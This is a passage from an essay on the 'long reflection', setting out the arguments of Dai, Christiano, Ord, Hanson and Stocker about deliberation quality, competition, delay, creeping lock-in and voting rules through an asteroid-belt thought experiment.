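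Dai also wondered why anyone would bother to reason well. People often think and argue to look clever or loyal, which helps them find allies and advance their careers. He was unsure what would happen to that motive once AI systems did the competing.

Citizens who only debate may also lose touch with evidence. A reader who replied to *For A Deep Reflection* argued that any step in a chain of reasoning may be wrong, so the longer people go without testing their ideas against the world, the more likely they are to make a catastrophic mistake. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right, there is about a 37 per cent chance that every step in a hundred-step argument is right. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, an essay written to find ways the long reflection could go wrong, raises the concern that restricting physical progress would weaken people's rationality and their capacity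 for moral progress.

This objection applies less to claim-and-defer than to a full pause, because people on Earth can go on inventing and building. They could even try habitats on one asteroid and computers on another. But if people settle in the habitats and raise children there, ending the trial means evicting them.

Christiano thought careful people could supply some of the missing discipline themselves. They could look for any choice that would make them lose in open competition and ask whether they still endorsed it. Countries could also compete in safer ways, such as by being good places to live. If Alice's leaders ran a foolish debate, her citizens could move to Bob's country, but this would put pressure on her leaders only if the citizens kept their say over the belt when they moved.

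### Two guesses about the cost

Dai asked Christiano what fraction of the future's potential value people would lose by failing to deliberate correctly. Dai's own answer was "easily" more than 50 per cent. Christiano guessed a loss of 10 per cent from "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and a further 10 per cent from hard ones.

These numbers are guesses, and Christiano said the concept was hard to define. Dai based his number on the ways reasoning might drift and on signs of decline he saw around him. He said that people in local policy debates had begun to weigh arguments by the speaker's race and sex. Several people close to him had become sure that the American presidential election had been stolen, and he couldn't talk them out of it. He conceded that he had no direct evidence that such declines last forever.

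Christiano saw little evidence for widespread permanent decline. He thought threats of violence or insecure property were essential to many scenarios of societal decline, and decoupling is supposed to protect people from both. Dai asked what mechanism would make people "snap out of" bad ideas, and whether Christiano knew of some history that Dai didn't.

Christiano thought the easy failures would come mainly from people locking in a bad view. Someone who tells her AI never to let her change her mind gets no benefit from a longer debate. He was therefore inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI could make possible. He thought totalitarian governments accounted for only a small part of this risk, so Alice's citizens could cause most of the damage through their own free, individual choices.

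In the worked example, the best use of the belt was worth 100, and claiming it and choosing at once was worth 55. A claim that leaves every use open is worth 80 − 5 = 75 if bad deliberation loses 20 per cent of the best value, and 45 if it loses half. Deferring is better than deciding at once if the loss is below 40 per cent, a threshold that lies between the two men's guesses. However, the figure of 55 is based on the assumption that citizens who chose today would do as well as a coin toss. If they reason as badly as Dai fears, they might do worse.

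*The Long (Self-)Correction* (Dai, 2026) lists eight human flaws, including being bad at philosophy, not realising it, and being easily led astray by flattery or plausible arguments. More time to think wouldn't be enough to fix these. But people have somehow made progress on them over a very long period, and Dai hoped this would continue if nobody gained the power to derail it permanently. A claim would give Alice's citizens time, but whoever controlled her machines might also be able to derail that progress for good.

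The estimates also affect how valuable competition is as a check on reasoning. Christiano thought it might cut the easy failures in half, which would preserve about 5 per cent of the future's value. In Dai's model of a contest over a galaxy, the players destroyed a quarter of everything at stake. On Christiano's numbers, that loss would far outweigh the benefit of better thinking, but it might be worth accepting if nearly everyone would otherwise go permanently wrong.

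### Questions that interrupt the debate

Alice planned to think in peace while her AI systems handled the competition. One commenter on the 2021 proposal doubted that they could do so without involving her. In a strange enough situation, she may not know what she wants, and her AI may be unable to work it out. Suppose Bob offers to merge his guards with hers under a new AI built from both. Alice has never considered whether such a guard would still be hers, and she would have to decide as quickly as the competition required.

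The commenter expected competition to get stranger over time, because rivals try to surprise each other with new moves and technology keeps making more of them possible. If Alice's AI brings her one question about such a move in the first year, and the rate doubles every 30 years, it will bring her about a thousand a year by the end of a 300-year debate. Each answer may settle a small part of what the belt will be used for.

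She could let the AI guess her wishes, but then its guesses would start to shape the belt. She could also seek limits on what the two sides may do to each other, though Bob would have to agree to them. The commenter thought that without fairly strong limits, people would be overwhelmed quite quickly.

### Why the decision might never come

Even if Alice's citizens reason well, something has to make them stop deliberating and choose. The people who guard and administer the belt may prefer that they don't. Companies earn money from guarding it, officials collect fees, and trustees have influence they would lose once the belt had a final use. They can delay a decision without opposing it, just by asking for another study.

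Everyone else has to wait without getting much in return. Stocker asked how anyone could expect 500 generations to sacrifice their own interests for descendants further from them than we are from the builders of the pyramids. A 300-year debate would span only about 15 generations of the same length, but most of them would still die before it ended. They would have good reason to ask to use a little of the belt in the meantime.

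The losses from delay wouldn't force a choice either. Since a year's delay loses less than a billionth of the reachable universe, another year of debate seems worthwhile whenever it might improve the decision by more than that. The same reasoning applies the following year. The small yearly loss made it safe for Alice to wait, but it also means she may never reach a year in which waiting is obviously a mistake.

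The holders could use up the asteroid belt without ever deciding to. Suppose a council grants "temporary" leases on half a per cent of the remaining empty asteroids each year, and nobody ever ends one. No single year's leases look important, but after 300 years people are using about 78 per cent of the belt. The citizens never voted to fill it with mines and hotels, and a vote to empty it would now put millions of people out of work.

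Those people would also take part in the debate. Aristotle thought very carefully about ethics yet defended slavery, which his society depended on. Stocker suggested that philosophers during a long reflection might be equally blind to whatever their own society depended on. If Alice's citizens have lived off the belt for ten generations, they may sincerely conclude that its purpose is to support them.

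A reauthorisation clause can force a review on a certain date, but it can't make the reviewers reach a conclusion. Alice might do better to make it harder for the citizens to start using the belt permanently without ever deciding to. Every lease could expire unless the citizens voted to renew it, and leaseholders could pay in advance for removing whatever they build. The belt would then stay empty unless the citizens voted to use it. This default favours citizens who want wilderness, although less permanently than unplanned leases favour everyone else.

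### Hanson's objection and the replies to it

In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (October 2021), Hanson argued that a long reflection might go on forever. Many small choices tend to push in the same direction, and within a few decades they often add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and he thought this coordination would deserve the name "world government".

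Living that way would also change what people wanted. They would get used to a static world of discussion about values, and many would come to see it as ideal. Stocker made a similar point when he asked why people who could keep up a shared philosophy project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop. And if stopping required a strong consensus, any small group could veto it.

Ord answered Hanson in the comments under *The Long (Self-)Correction*. He said that neither he nor MacAskill had proposed a ban on all new technologies and choices, and he called that idea a straw man. Only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, would wait until people were confident that the risk was low or unavoidable. He also opposed setting up a formal structure, arguing that philosophy had made great progress over three thousand years without one and that a formal process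 might be more likely to get stuck.

This answers much of the complaint about a static world, since daily life and most technology could go on changing. Hanson had some basis for his broader reading, because the passage he quoted from *The Precipice* includes genetic improvements to human biology and the freedom to adopt new biological forms among the steps to think about first. Ord's reply also doesn't answer Hanson's point about small choices. If people postpone only radical choices, smaller ones keep accumulating, as the leases did in the belt.

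In another discussion, a defender of the long reflection suggested allowing changes that are extremely hard to reverse, as long as reversing them is possible in principle. Hanson replied that if you ignore how hard a change is to reverse, it isn't clear that anything short of extinction is irreversible. Under such a rule, Alice's council could cover the belt with hotels because someone could in theory take them down.

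Others thought even an endless reflection would be better than extinction or a future that people today would hate. They pointed out that most human societies changed very slowly until the Industrial Revolution. Hanson said he would prefer an unrestrained economy of uploaded minds to a reflection that never ended. The dispute is therefore partly about what kind of future is worth having, which more evidence about institutions wouldn't settle.

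A much shorter reflection would avoid some of these problems. If AI systems can complete it in a few years, as *For A Deep Reflection* hopes, nobody will grow up thinking that endless debate is normal. Stocker considered a computer that could finish the reflection in days. He objected that building it would resemble the long reflection itself, and that people could still set themselves on a disastrous path before it was ready. Ord imagined the reflection taking place before superintelligence, ideally with thousands of years to complete it. Alice may not have that option, because the AI systems that guard her claim could be among the technologies Ord wants to delay.

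Dai worried more that people would stop too soon, and told Ord that collective overconfidence might lead them to do so. Ord expected such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. A voting rule can't easily guard against both stopping too soon and never finishing. If five groups must all agree to finish, and each separately has an 80 per cent chance of being ready, they finish only about a third of the time, and one determined group can hold out forever. If a simple majority is enough, and each decade brings a 1 per cent chance that a majority becomes wrongly certain, there is about a 26 per cent chance of ending too soon over 300 years.

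Ord can leave this question open because philosophy has never needed anyone to declare it finished, but Alice has to settle it. Her machines are set to wait for a signed message, so someone must decide in advance whose signature they will accept.
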